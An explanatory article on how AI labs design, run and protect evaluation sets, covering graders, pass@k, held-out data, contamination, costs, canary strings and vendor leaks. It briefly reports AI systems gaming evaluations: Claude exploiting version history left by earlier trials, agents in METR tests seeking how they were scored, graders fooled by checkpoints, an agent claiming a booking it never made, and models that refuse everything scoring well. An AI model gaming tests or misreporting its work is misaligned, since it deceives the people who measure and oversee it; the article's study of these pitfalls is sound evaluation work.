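# How AI labs choose their evaluation sets, and why they guard them

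## What an evaluation set is and where labs use it

An evaluation tests an AI system by giving it an input and scoring its output or actions according to a rule. Labs, the companies and institutes that build large AI models, run evaluations on both finished and half-trained models. An evaluation set is a collection of tests, or tasks, that measures one ability or behaviour, such as repairing software or handling customer complaints. An evaluation suite is all the sets that a lab runs on a model. A benchmark is a set, often public, that people use to compare models from different developers. Many of the sets that labs rely on day to day are private, and labs guard them as valuable property.

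Labs rely on benchmark scores to choose data mixtures, training settings and which version of a model to ship, according to *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, a lecture by Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helped to build the open model Olmo 3.

### The parts of a task

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for software teams, outlines a task in which a customer-support agent must handle a refund for a frustrated customer. An agent is a model that works through many steps and uses software tools.

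The instruction is the support job and the customer's complaint. A second language model usually plays the customer. The starting environment is a mock company with records of tickets and refunds, and tools for reading the refund policy, verifying an identity, paying a refund and sending a confirmation. Anthropic calls each attempt by the agent a trial. A trial produces a transcript (everything the agent wrote and did) and an outcome (the state of the environment at the end). The two can conflict. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight when the database holds no reservation.

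A grader, which can be code, another model or a person, scores the attempt. In the refund task, code checks that the ticket is closed and the refund processed, that the agent verified the customer's identity, paid no more than 100 and sent a confirmation, and that the conversation took at most ten turns. Another model reads the transcript and uses a short rubric to judge whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and stuck to the policy it had looked up. The designer must also decide how to combine the checks. An agent that does everything except send the confirmation scores zero if every check must pass, but it might pass if the checks are weighted and the total only has to reach a threshold. Anthropic included this many graders for illustration, and most real tasks use fewer.

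Models vary from run to run, so one trial settles little. There are two common ways to combine several. The measure pass@k is the chance that at least one of k trials succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. An agent that succeeds 75% of the time has a pass@3 of about 98% and a pass^3 of about 42%. A programmer who can throw away bad drafts may care about the former; a company whose customers each get one attempt should care about the latter. To estimate pass@k, evaluators usually run more trials than k. With n trials and c successes on a task, the estimate is

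$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

where the fraction is the chance that k trials drawn from the n are all failures. Ten trials with three successes give a pass@5 of 92%. Simply plugging the observed 30% success rate into $1-(1-p)^5$ gives 83%, and that shortcut comes out too low on average. The score for the whole set is the average over its tasks.

An evaluation runs inside a harness, the software that gives the model its instructions and tools, runs the tasks and records the results. The harness has to restore a clean environment before every trial. In some internal tests, Anthropic found that its model Claude had gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left by earlier trials. A score measures the model and the harness together, and the harness can determine the result. Lambert cites a puzzle environment on which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% with no harness and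 97.1% with one that people had built by hand for the purpose.

### One model, from trial runs to release

Commercial labs disclose little about how they use evaluations before release. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit, published nearly everything about Olmo 3, including the data, the code and the intermediate versions. The Olmo 3 models are small by commercial standards, at 7 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), but Ai2's sequence of decisions is easy to follow.

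Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text, here up to 5.9 trillion tokens (word fragments) of it. Nobody can afford to try out several data mixtures at that scale. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe how they trained a swarm of tiny models instead, with 30 million parameters each, every one on a different mixture of web pages, code, scientific papers and other sources. Models that small fail almost every maths or coding problem, so a pass rate would show nothing. The team's "Base Easy" suite measures how much probability a model gives to the correct answer:

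$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{-\log_2 P(\text{answer} \mid \text{question})}{\text{length of the answer in bytes}}$$

Lower scores are better. A model that gives a four-byte answer a probability of 1/16 scores 1.0, and one that gives it 1/4 scores 0.5. Both might still get the question wrong if asked to write out an answer, but the second is closer to getting it right. The team used these scores to fit a formula for each task that predicted how any mixture would do, then chose the mixture with the best predicted average. The suite therefore helped decide what the full-sized model would be trained on.

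The next stage was midtraining, which used a further 100 billion tokens selected to improve particular abilities. To judge a candidate dataset, the team typically continued training on 5 billion tokens from it mixed with 5 billion tokens of ordinary web text, and compared the result with a run on web text alone. For maths, it considered 25 sources in 80 such runs and kept five. The team then ran five rounds of trials with complete mixtures and scored them on a harder suite, "Base Main". It also gave the trial models brief instruction training and tested them again to check whether the gains lasted into the next stage.

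The next stage, post-training, turns a text predictor into an assistant. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 first to imitate worked examples, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted problems and was rewarded for success as measured by an automatic score. The evaluations at this stage covered tasks a user would recognise: competition maths, programming, following precise instructions and chat. For the imitation step, they trained candidates at four learning rates (how strongly each example changes the model), used the chat suite to shortlist them, and then asked each a series of "vibe-test" questions before choosing. Evaluation used 10 to 20% of the computing budget while the team developed this recipe, partly because reasoning models write long answers.

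Labs also use scores when deciding whether to keep training a model. After the first release, the team extended reinforcement learning on the 32-billion-parameter model from 750 steps to 2,300. Its score on IFBench, a test of precise instruction-following, rose from 47.6 to 68.1, while its score on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, fell from 74.2 to 69.1. Ai2 accepted this trade-off and released the new version as Olmo 3.1.

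At a lab with more powerful models, the evaluations just before release help decide both whether to release a model and under what conditions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, covers misuse, cyberattack skills and misaligned behaviour as well as ability. Anthropic ran most of the tests itself, generally on the final snapshot of the model, though some used a "helpful-only" version without safeguards. Outside testers also tried different iterations, and Anthropic used their findings in its launch decision. The company judged that the model could help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It therefore released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as its predecessor. By contrast, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for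 GPT-6 Astra reports that the model reached the company's "Critical" level of cyber capability, and OpenAI released it with much stronger protections.

### Training, development and held-out data

Machine learning traditionally splits data in two. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, says that "anything goes on the training set". Researchers then use the test set to rank the resulting models. Labs need to divide the data into three. The model learns from the training data. Developers use a development set to choose between versions of the model, but don't train on it. They don't use the held-out set for training or day-to-day decisions, so its score can be used to check the scores on the other two.

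Contamination occurs when a model is trained on tasks or answers that later appear in its tests. It often happens by accident. Ettinger and colleagues, for example, found entire test or validation sets from benchmarks inside existing training datasets, and removed them.

Hill-climbing means changing a model repeatedly and keeping the changes that raise a chosen score. It can happen without contamination, which is the presence of test questions in the model's training data.

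Hill-climbing is also why a set stops being held out once people consult it every day. Suppose a model has an even chance on each of 400 tasks. Its score will vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 2.5 points. If a team tries 100 changes, none of which has any effect, and keeps the version with the best score, that version will typically score about 56%. On 400 fresh tasks it would fall back to about 50%, because the team picked it for happening to do well on the original tasks, even though nobody trained on them. Google researchers described the same pattern in machine-learning competitions, where an entrant's leaderboard score can keep rising while the model's true performance stays the same. Google Research's *The reusable holdout* (2015) sets out their remedy, which is to let analysts query the held-out data only through an algorithm that limits how much each answer reveals.

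The practical harm from this is less clear. Research on benchmark reuse has mostly found that this kind of repeated peeking inflates scores only a little. One such study, by Roelofs, Shankar and colleagues (2019), looked at over one hundred Kaggle competitions and compared the public ranking that entrants checked throughout with a final ranking on data used only once. But besides picking the luckiest of many attempts, labs also make training data with a particular test in mind. The Olmo team took the 7,500 training problems that accompany MATH, a public benchmark, and generated 100 similar problems from each. In a trial run, this material raised the MATH score by 13.2 points. This is legitimate, and the model may well have become better at mathematics, but the MATH score alone can no longer show how far the improvement extends beyond problems like those in MATH.

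Ettinger and colleagues set aside four benchmarks that they did not run on Olmo 3 before release. Between the 32-billion-parameter base models of Olmo 2 and Olmo 3, the average score on the maths development sets rose by 8.0 points, and the score on the held-out maths benchmark rose by 7.6. For code, the gains were 19.2 and 13.6 points. Points on different tests are not strictly comparable, but most of the progress seems to have been real. Keeping a set fully separate is difficult, though. The team used RULER to develop the model's handling of long documents and reserved HELMET for the final check, but the two benchmarks turned out to share some tasks.

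### Capability and regression evaluations

Developers also sort evaluations by the score they expect. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, and it should start with a low pass rate so that there is room to improve. A regression evaluation tests whether the model can still do what it did before. Its pass rate should be near 100%, and any drop is a warning that the model may have gotten worse.

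Labs check for losses as well as gains because a change that improves one skill can weaken another. In one of the Olmo trial runs, adding synthetic reasoning data raised the score on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 18.4 to 26.8, but lowered the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 55.2 to 53.7. Averages can also hide losses. If a new version fixes 40 answers out of 1,000 and breaks 35 others, the score rises by only half a point. Ai2's *olmo-eval* (2026), a tool for use during model development, therefore compares two versions question by question and reports the smallest difference it can distinguish from noise. That threshold varies between sets. Repeated runs of the same model differed by about 1.5 points on the science benchmark GPQA and by 0.2 on MMLU, so a one-point drop deserves attention on MMLU but hardly any on GPQA.

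A set used to measure improvement can later be used to catch regressions. For example, a support agent might complete 30 of 100 refund tasks at first, then 98 after the team spends months working on its instructions and training. The set can then show almost no further improvement, so the team starts running it continuously to catch any drop in performance. Anthropic calls this graduating. A near-perfect score on a graduated set is also weak evidence of general skill, because the team tuned the agent on those same tasks.

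An evaluation set is saturated when models score so high on it that it no longer separates better models from worse ones. One example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers once used to test new methods. Current methods score about 99.87% on it, according to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025).

A saturated set can still catch regressions, but it is little help in judging how far an ability extends, as Anthropic found before releasing Mythos 5.1. On a test of running influence campaigns, the model's helpful-only version scored in the range Anthropic associates with a higher tier of manipulation risk. Anthropic recorded the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people as targets.

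### Public, third-party and internal sets

Anyone can download a public benchmark, run it and dispute the result. Outside organisations own and run private benchmarks, keeping most or all of the tasks to themselves. Labs also have their own internal sets, which may come from their products. For example, Anthropic built sets for its programming agent Claude Code that first covered narrow matters such as concise answers and file edits, and later covered over-engineering.

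An evaluation set owned by a third party may still have ties to a lab. The company Epoch AI hired mathematicians to write FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems. OpenAI paid for it, and the two did not disclose the arrangement until OpenAI announced its o3 model with a FrontierMath score. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) reports that OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. This does not show that OpenAI trained on them, but outsiders had little more than that promise to rely on.

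Who owns an evaluation set also does not determine how a lab uses it. The four benchmarks that the Olmo team held out were all public, and a lab can hill-climb every day on a set that nobody else has seen. Ai2 disclosed which sets it had held out. Commercial labs generally do not, so a reader of their published scores cannot tell a development set from a true test. *Building on evaluation quicksand*, an essay in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, complains about this lack of disclosure.

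### History: from shared benchmarks to internal suites

Shared benchmarks began as a way to manage research money. In the 1980s Charles Wayne, who ran speech-technology programmes at the US defence research agency DARPA, made the groups he funded test their systems on common data. Some objected to two tests a year, but the textbook *Fairness and machine learning* (2021) recounts that they were soon testing themselves every hour, which was the start of hill-climbing. TIMIT, a collection of recorded speech whose prototype came out on CD-ROM in December 1988, already had separate training and test data. Over the following decades, beating the best published score became the usual way to justify a new method, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* describes benchmarking as the field's dominant methodology.

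These shared tests quickly stopped being useful for measuring language models. Lambert divides recent evaluation into eras: knowledge and chat style in 2022 and 2023, then a wider range of skills including maths and code, hard reasoning problems from 2024, and now whole pieces of professional work. The questions in MATH came from existing sources, while those in GDPval, a newer set of workplace tasks, came from people with an average of 14 years' experience in their industries.

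Labs meanwhile began to make and alter tests themselves. OpenAI tracked GPT-4's training partly with datasets it never published, and in 2024 it released SWE-bench Verified, its revision of a public benchmark built from real software bugs. By 2026, according to Lambert, a typical lab was repeatedly adjusting its models to score higher on about fifty prioritised evaluations, and reporting only a public subset of them when it released a model.

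## Why labs invest in evaluation sets and keep them private

Labs train far more versions of a model than they release. Ege Erdil is chief technology officer of Mechanize, a company that sells training and test tasks to labs. In the company's 2026 discussion *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, he says that for each released model there are hundreds of unreleased checkpoints (saved versions). People try different training methods in parallel and merge the results, which produces a slightly different checkpoint every day. A team that couldn't score these checkpoints could pursue a method that makes the model worse while believing that it works.

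### Faster decisions and a common standard

Most daily changes have small effects, and small effects are hard to measure. Suppose a set has 300 tasks and the model has an even chance of solving each one. If the lab runs every task once, the scores of two equally good checkpoints will typically differ by about 4 points, so a real gain of 2 points is hard to distinguish from chance. With 36 attempts per task, the typical difference falls to 0.7 points and the lab can detect the gain, but each checkpoint then requires 10,800 attempts. Erdil says labs often run each task dozens of times for this reason. Better tasks also help. Lambert argued in Interconnects in 2024 that labs improve their internal tests mainly to gain statistical power, the ability to tell a real difference between training runs from luck.

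According to Anthropic, companies that build products on other people's models can upgrade to a new model within days if they have their own tests, because they can quickly work out its strengths and adjust their prompts. Companies without tests face weeks of testing. Anthropic itself often builds features that work only passably with the current model, betting that models will handle them well in a few months. It writes tests for these features early and runs them on each new model to see which features now work well.

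A poor set can mislead, though. Qodo, a startup that makes code-review software, was unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 at first, because it tested the model on writing code in a single attempt. The model had improved on longer and more complex jobs, which Qodo saw clearly only after it built new tests.

Writing tests also makes people agree on what they want. Two engineers can read the same specification and have different ideas of how an agent should handle an unusual case, and a task with a pass mark settles the question. Descript, whose agent edits video, built its tests around three demands: don't break things, do what I asked, and do it well. Its product team defined the criteria, a language model applies them, and people periodically check the model's judgements. Anthropic thinks tests can become the best way for product staff and researchers to communicate, since they turn a product goal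 into a number that researchers can try to raise. This evidence comes from one lab and its customers, with no comparison to similar teams that didn't use tests.

### Choosing what to train for

In *The Second Half* (April 2025), Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, makes a more ambitious argument for investing in tests. For decades, he writes, the prestige in AI went to new methods. The paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, had more than 160,000 citations, while the report on the translation contest that served as its main benchmark had about 1,300. Tasks seemed easy to come by, because researchers could turn something people already did, such as translation or chess, into a benchmark.

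Yao argues that this changed once labs had a general recipe: train a large model on vast amounts of text, let it reason before it acts, and apply reinforcement learning. A method invented for one task might improve results on it by 5%, while the next general reasoning model improves them by 30% without being designed for that task. Researchers can write harder benchmarks, but the same recipe solves those too, and sooner each time. The hard part is then deciding what to use the recipe for, and Yao concludes that "evaluation becomes more important than training".

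He worries mainly about usefulness. By 2025 models had outscored most people on bar exams and reached gold-medal level in mathematics and programming olympiads, yet he saw little effect on economic output. He blames the way researchers build tests. In a typical benchmark, an agent gets a task and works alone until it finishes, whereas a real customer-service agent has to keep talking to the customer. Researchers also treat every task as separate, but a software engineer gets faster at fixing a codebase as she gets to know it. Labs have little reason to build that kind of learning into their models if they never test for it.

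In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, published in October, Lambert (2026) writes, "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard." He says that raising scores is expensive, but that labs have a much clearer idea of how to do it than of how to create meaningful benchmarks at the frontier. A November test by Epoch AI fits this view. *Our latest work* reports that Epoch tried six models on real tasks from its own office, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's index of model capabilities.

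Yao's argument depends on the recipe working on whatever target a lab picks, but reinforcement learning needs a score that software can compute. For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain gathered answers from 18 people at labs and at startups that sell training tasks. One researcher pointed out that many programs may pass the same automatic checks while some are much better designed than others. If nobody can write a good grader, a lab may be unable to train for what it wants, even when it knows exactly what that is. This makes the recipe less general than Yao suggests and a good grader more valuable.

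### What labs pay for tasks

Vendors that make test tasks usually also make reinforcement learning environments, which are automatically scored tasks that labs use to train models rather than test them. These environments have the same parts as tests. Most of the known prices are for training tasks.

Barber and Denain's interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000. In rare cases, a very complex software task might cost $20,000. The simulated software that the tasks run in can cost more. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that a replica of a website often costs about $20,000 and that OpenAI has bought hundreds. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned around $300,000 for a faithful copy of a complex product such as the messaging program Slack. A lab can use one replica for hundreds of tasks and several generations of models.

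Tests are a small part of this trade. An employee of one startup estimated that it gets 10 to 20 times as many requests for training environments as for benchmarks. A single test can still be expensive. Lambert wrote in 2024 that the cost of making one good evaluation was approaching millions of dollars. Humanity's Last Exam, a public benchmark of very hard questions, had a $500,000 prize pool for contributors.

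Much of the money goes to people with specialist knowledge. *Feeding the machine*, a 2025 article from The Verge, roughly estimates that labs were spending over $10 billion a year on training data, with about five companies accounting for the vast majority. A founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts "isn't that hard" and that the hard part is managing them and controlling quality. Vendors have to make sure that contractors aren't passing the work to a language model. If no model can solve a task, the vendor may also need a second expert to solve it without seeing the answer, to show that it can be solved.

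### Why a test task may be worth more than a training task

The Mechanize discussion gives two reasons for labs to spend more on each test task than on each training task. Stephen Yang, an engineer at Mechanize, points out that models learn little from each reinforcement learning task, so labs need many and look for cheap ones. Researchers can learn from far fewer test results, and their time is scarce, so noisy tests waste it.

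Erdil argues that labs invest in evaluation sets because they can reuse them. A training run typically uses each task only a couple of times, because a model trained on too little variety doesn't learn skills that carry over to new tasks. Researchers run a test they trust on many successive checkpoints. A lab still uses more compute for training than for testing overall, but it may use more on a single test task than on a single training task.

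By a rough estimate, a lab could spend more than 20 times as much on computing for a test task as for a training task. *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* (Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu, 2025) assumes that one attempt at a training task will soon take 500,000 tokens. That would cost $7.50 at $15 per million tokens, the public price of xAI's Grok 4 at the time. The paper also assumes 64 attempts per run and five runs over the life of the task, which brings the total to $2,400. If a lab attempts a test task of the same length 36 times on each of 200 checkpoints, the computing costs $54,000. The true gap may be smaller, because a lab can run its own models for less than the public price and needn't run every test on every checkpoint. Even so, it would make little sense to save a few hundred dollars on the test task itself.

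Erdil and colleagues used their calculation to predict that labs would pay a few thousand dollars per training task within about a year. In interviews some months later, Barber and Denain found that most prices were still below that. Mechanize sells carefully made tasks, so it benefits if labs believe that cheap ones are wasteful.

A faulty training task wastes some compute and may teach the model one bad habit, but a faulty test affects every decision that relies on it. If the test's grader rejects all answers, every checkpoint loses the same amount and their ranking stays the same, but if the grader can be fooled, the lab may keep the checkpoint that is best at fooling it.

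### How disclosure reduces the value of a test

Once tasks are on the web, they can end up in training data by accident. PRM800K, a dataset that OpenAI released for training models to reason, contains some of the test problems from the MATH benchmark. OpenAI wasn't using those problems as a test, but many people who later trained on PRM800K were, so they unknowingly tested their models on problems the models had trained on. Tasks can also spread through text that models generate. Lambert traced contamination in several top entries on a public leaderboard to a dataset of prompts that a language model had written. The model had reproduced runs of up to 13 words from the benchmark's prompts.

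Rivals can also deliberately train towards a test without copying its questions. A competitor with a few dozen leaked tasks could generate thousands more like them, as the Olmo team did with the training problems for MATH. It would then catch up on the ability without having to work out that the ability mattered or how to grade it.

The list of tests is sensitive even without the tasks, because it shows what a lab is working on. The best evidence that labs worry about this comes from the trade in training data. In June 2025 Meta agreed to take a 49% stake in Scale AI, which supplied data to most of Meta's competitors. Reuters' *Google, Scale AI's largest customer, plans split after Meta deal* (2025) reported that Google had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale that year and now intended to leave. Microsoft and xAI were also looking elsewhere. Five people familiar with the matter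 said Meta's competitors feared that their research priorities and road maps would reach Meta, since customers often gave Scale proprietary data and prototype products. Fortune (2025) reported days later that OpenAI was also phasing out its work with Scale, though Reuters reported that it had decided to pull back months before the deal.

A purchase request can also reveal a lab's interests. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, which summarised an August 2026 Forbes report, the Chinese company Tencent had prepared a request to American vendors for training data on finance, cybersecurity and self-improving AI. A list of a lab's tests would reveal at least as much, because each test also defines what the lab would count as success.

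Labs respond partly by doing more of the work themselves. Barber and Denain heard of "substantially more in-housing". The motives were confidentiality, avoiding vendors' profit margins, and using expertise that labs already have, for example in AI research.

### Canary strings

A canary string is a unique run of characters, usually a long random identifier, that the makers of a test put in its files. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. BIG-bench, a large public collection of language tasks, introduced the practice in 2022. Its string was meant to appear in discussions of the tasks as well as in the tasks.

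The method relies on cooperation. A developer who doesn't search for the canary string gets no benefit from it, and somebody who copies a single question into a blog post will probably leave out the string. Developers can instead search for the text of the questions, which also catches copies without the string, though both methods may miss a paraphrase. Searching for the text requires having the questions, so it can't protect a set that its owner keeps secret from developers.

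People also use canaries to look for contamination after training. Versions of Claude and Llama, for example, have reproduced the BIG-bench canary string. This shows the string was in their training data, but the tasks may not have been, because the string also appears on pages that only discuss it.

A model's failure to recite a canary is weak evidence that it never saw the test. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) studied a related kind of canary, invented training records with known secrets, which researchers use to check whether a model leaks private data. They found that a model could copy a secret that appeared in its input, yet fail to recall it once the secret was removed, even after many repetitions in training. Recall could become reliable when training required the model to predict the secret from the surrounding text. It also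 varied with when the canary appeared and which other canaries accompanied it.

These experiments used fine-tuning, in which an already trained model learns from further examples. In pretraining, a model normally predicts all of the text, which should make recall more likely. A check is more likely to wrongly find no contamination when test material enters later, as the question in a question-and-answer pair.

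### Sending tests to a rival's model

To test a competitor's model on a private set, a lab usually has to send the tasks to the competitor's servers. The competitor then receives every instruction and, if the task is for an agent, every file and tool result the model reads. It doesn't get the grader or the reference answer unless the lab sends those too, but it could hire experts to write its own.

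Contract terms can forbid the competitor from keeping the prompts or training on them, but the lab has no direct way to check. The lab can limit the damage by sending only part of the set. It avoids the problem with open-weight models, which anyone can download, because it can run them on its own machines.

In 2024, OpenAI offered to run developers' evaluations free of charge, up to seven a week until the end of the year, if they shared them with the company. According to Lambert, it did this because good evaluations are worth far more than the computing needed to run them.

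### Leaks at vendors

Vendors work for several labs at once, so a single lapse can expose several of them. In 2025 Business Insider found that Scale AI had been running projects for Google, Meta and xAI in public Google Docs. Anyone with a link could open the documents and edit some of them. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* says the 85 documents included internal instructions, training data and at least seven confidential manuals for Google projects.

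Mercor, which recruits professionals to write tasks and data for labs including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, confirmed a security breach in the spring of 2026. Hackers had planted malicious code in LiteLLM, a free program that thousands of companies use to connect to AI services. The extortion group Lapsus$ then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data. Some reports said the stolen material included customers' datasets and details of their secret projects, but Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, described those reports as unconfirmed. The OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026) lists AI training information among the exposed data, but an AI wrote that summary. Neither Scale nor Mercor is known to have exposed an evaluation set.

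After the data breach at Mercor, Meta paused its work with the company indefinitely, while OpenAI continued its projects and investigated whether its training data had been exposed, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* reports that the alleged asking price for the data was $1 million, when Mercor was paying its contractors over $1.5 million a day. The comparison suggests that stolen work could be cheap, but it is only suggestive because, as Kannegieter notes, no outsider knows what the files contained. Mercor recovered quickly, and by July it was in talks that would double its value, according to Dina (2026) in *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune*.

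AI agents can also threaten secrecy. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents under test had sought information about how they were being scored.

### Are evaluation sets strategic assets?

Many of the people who describe evaluation sets as strategic assets sell them for a living. Mechanize is one example, and Barber and Denain's interviewees included founders of companies that sell environments. Yao and Lambert have less obvious commercial reasons for their views, but they argue that choosing good tests matters, not that the tests should be secret. Yao's examples of better design, Chatbot Arena and tau-bench, are both public.

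How labs spend their money is better evidence. Two founders independently told Barber and Denain that a lab pays four to five times as much for a task that the vendor sells to nobody else. Part of this premium replaces lost sales, since a vendor that could have sold the same task to five labs must charge about five times as much to earn the same revenue. But a lab that pays the premium must think exclusive use is worth that much. Google's plan to leave Scale is further evidence, because replacing such a large supplier is disruptive.

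Other purchases suggest less concern about keeping tasks private, because labs also buy tasks that their competitors can buy, and from vendors that serve overseas rivals. Two entrepreneurs estimated for Forbes that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data companies. In December 2026 Mercor's chief executive confirmed that it has Chinese customers. He put their share at under 1% of revenue and denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models (Kulikova, *AI-market billionaires fall out over Mercor*, 2026, in Russian).

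Evaluation sets also lose their value quickly. Scores on SWE-bench Verified went from 40% to over 80% in a year, according to Anthropic. Secrecy can prevent contamination, but it can't stop models from getting better at the work being tested. A set that is nearly obsolete after a year is a poor long-term barrier to competitors. A lab should get a longer-lasting advantage from staff who can write the next set and from the product experience they use to decide what to test.

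An evaluation set can be a good investment even if it is useful only for a short time. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026, or roughly $52 million a day. At that rate, a $2 million evaluation set costs less than an hour of computing, and it pays for itself if it prevents one failed experiment of that size. These figures also weaken the case for secrecy, because any rival with a comparable budget can easily afford to build its own set. A leak would save that rival some months of work and some mistakes, which matters most when the set covers an ability that others haven't yet thought to measure.

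Labs also publish tests that took a lot of work to build. OpenAI has released SWE-bench Verified and MLE-bench, which tests whether agents can do machine-learning engineering. Publishing a test lets customers compare the lab's models with others on tasks the lab considers important, and it gets outside researchers working on those tasks. Outsiders also find mistakes in public tests, as they did in audits of SWE-bench, whereas a lab has to find the faults in a private set itself or pay someone to look.

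The case for secrecy is therefore strongest for held-out tasks, which stop working as a check once models have trained on them, and for tests of abilities that a lab hasn't announced. It is weaker for a set that is nearly saturated or that competitors could easily reproduce. Labs can also publish a set without disclosing how they use it. Lambert noted in 2024 that labs reported scores but withheld the settings used to produce them.

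## Deciding which abilities and behaviours to test

A lab can't test everything people ask its models to do, so it chooses from tasks drawn from user complaints, manual checks by staff, plans for future models, samples of paid work, lists of dangerous capabilities and public benchmarks. Each source misses something, so a lab that relies on only one will get a distorted picture of its model.

### Complaints, manual checks and logs

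Anthropic advises teams to start with the checks they already do by hand before each release and the common tasks that users try. If the product is already live, it also recommends going through the bug tracker and support queue and prioritizing the failures that affect users most. Anthropic says 20 to 50 simple tasks are a good start, because early changes to an agent usually have effects large enough to detect with a small set.

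Manual checks are easy to turn into tasks because staff already know what a good result looks like, but they only cover problems that staff thought of. User complaints reveal problems that nobody expected, but Anthropic warns that complaints are sparse, come from a self-selected group and lean towards severe failures, and that users rarely explain what went wrong. Users also don't complain about wrong answers that they believe.

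A set built from failures can also give a false impression of progress. Suppose an agent has an even chance of completing each of 100 jobs and fails 50 of them, and the team turns those 50 into a set. If the team reruns the same agent on the set, it will pass about 25 of the tasks. To avoid mistaking this for an improvement, the team should run each task several times before changing the agent. Even then, the score won't show how often users' requests succeed, because the team left out the jobs that went well.

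Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, builds its internal evaluation set, CursorBench, from work that succeeded. Jain's *How we compare model quality in Cursor* describes how the company traces finished code back to the request that produced it, to pair a real request with a working solution. The requests are short and often vague. According to Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, one task is just an error report and the word "fix". Another tests whether the agent questions the developer's mistaken claim about which part of the program is at fault or goes along with it. Cursor refreshes the set every few months, and by the third version the tasks involved about twice as much code as in the first.

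This method misses requests that engineers gave up on, because those left no finished code to trace. The sessions also come from Cursor's own engineers, who may use the tool differently from its customers. Cursor therefore also runs controlled experiments on live traffic, which catch changes that score well with a grader but that developers dislike. In one experiment, it removed the agent's semantic search tool (which finds code by meaning) and found that the tool mattered most for work such as answering questions about large codebases. Such experiments can show a team where it needs more tasks.

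ByteDance, the Chinese company behind the Seed models, looked at what its business customers were already requesting. Its *Seed 2.0 Official Launch* reports that the largest share of requests involved extracting knowledge from messy sources such as complex charts and documents. *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) reports that the team then selected and adapted benchmarks to match users' needs and used the resulting evaluation system to guide the model's development.

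ByteDance's usage data came from customers in mainland China who had joined an incentive programme and authorised the use of their data. Companies with confidential work may be less likely to agree. Usage logs also over-represent what the current model does well, because people stop asking for things it gets wrong.

### Testing both sides of a behaviour

When Anthropic built tests for web search in its Claude app, it found that it needed to test both when the model should search and when it shouldn't. Complaints often lead a team to focus on only one of these. If users report that an assistant gives outdated answers, for example, the team may collect only questions that need a web search and train the model until it searches for all of them. Anthropic wanted the model to avoid unnecessary searches but still do extensive research when a question called for it. Its set therefore included queries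 that should trigger a search, such as one about the weather, and queries that the model should answer from memory, such as who founded Apple.

Suppose a set has 100 queries of each kind, and a team is comparing three versions of an assistant:

| Version | Searches when it should | Answers from memory when it should | Score on search queries alone | Score on both kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always searches | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 100% | 50% |
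| Usually chooses correctly | 90 of 100 | 85 of 100 | 90% | 87.5% |
| Never searches | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0% | 50% |

A team that tested only queries that need a search would keep the first version, and its users would have to wait for a web search to learn who founded Apple. If it tested only queries that don't need one, it would keep the third version, which can't look up today's weather. The second version has the highest combined score, but the team still needs a separate score for each kind of query, because the first and third versions get the same total while failing on opposite kinds.

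Anthropic says getting the balance right took many rounds of changes to both the model's instructions and the set, and it keeps adding examples. The weather and the founding of Apple are easy cases. A question about who runs Apple is harder, because the model's answer from its training data may be out of date. A model that often misjudges questions like this could still get a near-perfect score on a set with only easy cases.

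Many behaviours need to be tested both in cases where they are right and in cases where they are wrong. If every task in a set has a developer blaming the wrong part of a program, an agent that always doubts the developer will score well. Similarly, a model that refuses everything will score well on a set of harmful requests, unless the set also includes harmless requests that look similar.

### Planned abilities and dangerous capabilities

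A lab can write tests for an ability before any model has it, as Anthropic does for features it is betting on. The drawback is that staff have to guess how people will use the ability, because logs and complaints come only from models people have already used.

In a 2026 Latent Space podcast interview, *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, two OpenAI employees described what they want to test next. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research, said the field was moving from tasks that take 15 minutes to ones that take hours or days. Olivia Watkins, of the Frontier Evals team, wanted some tasks that would take top engineers months, or whole teams weeks. Both also wanted to test judgement. For example, there may be several ways to speed up part of a program, and a good agent should choose a sensible one without detailed instructions. Glaese added that people care whether code is clean, easy to maintain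 and written in the style their team prefers, though these qualities are harder to measure.

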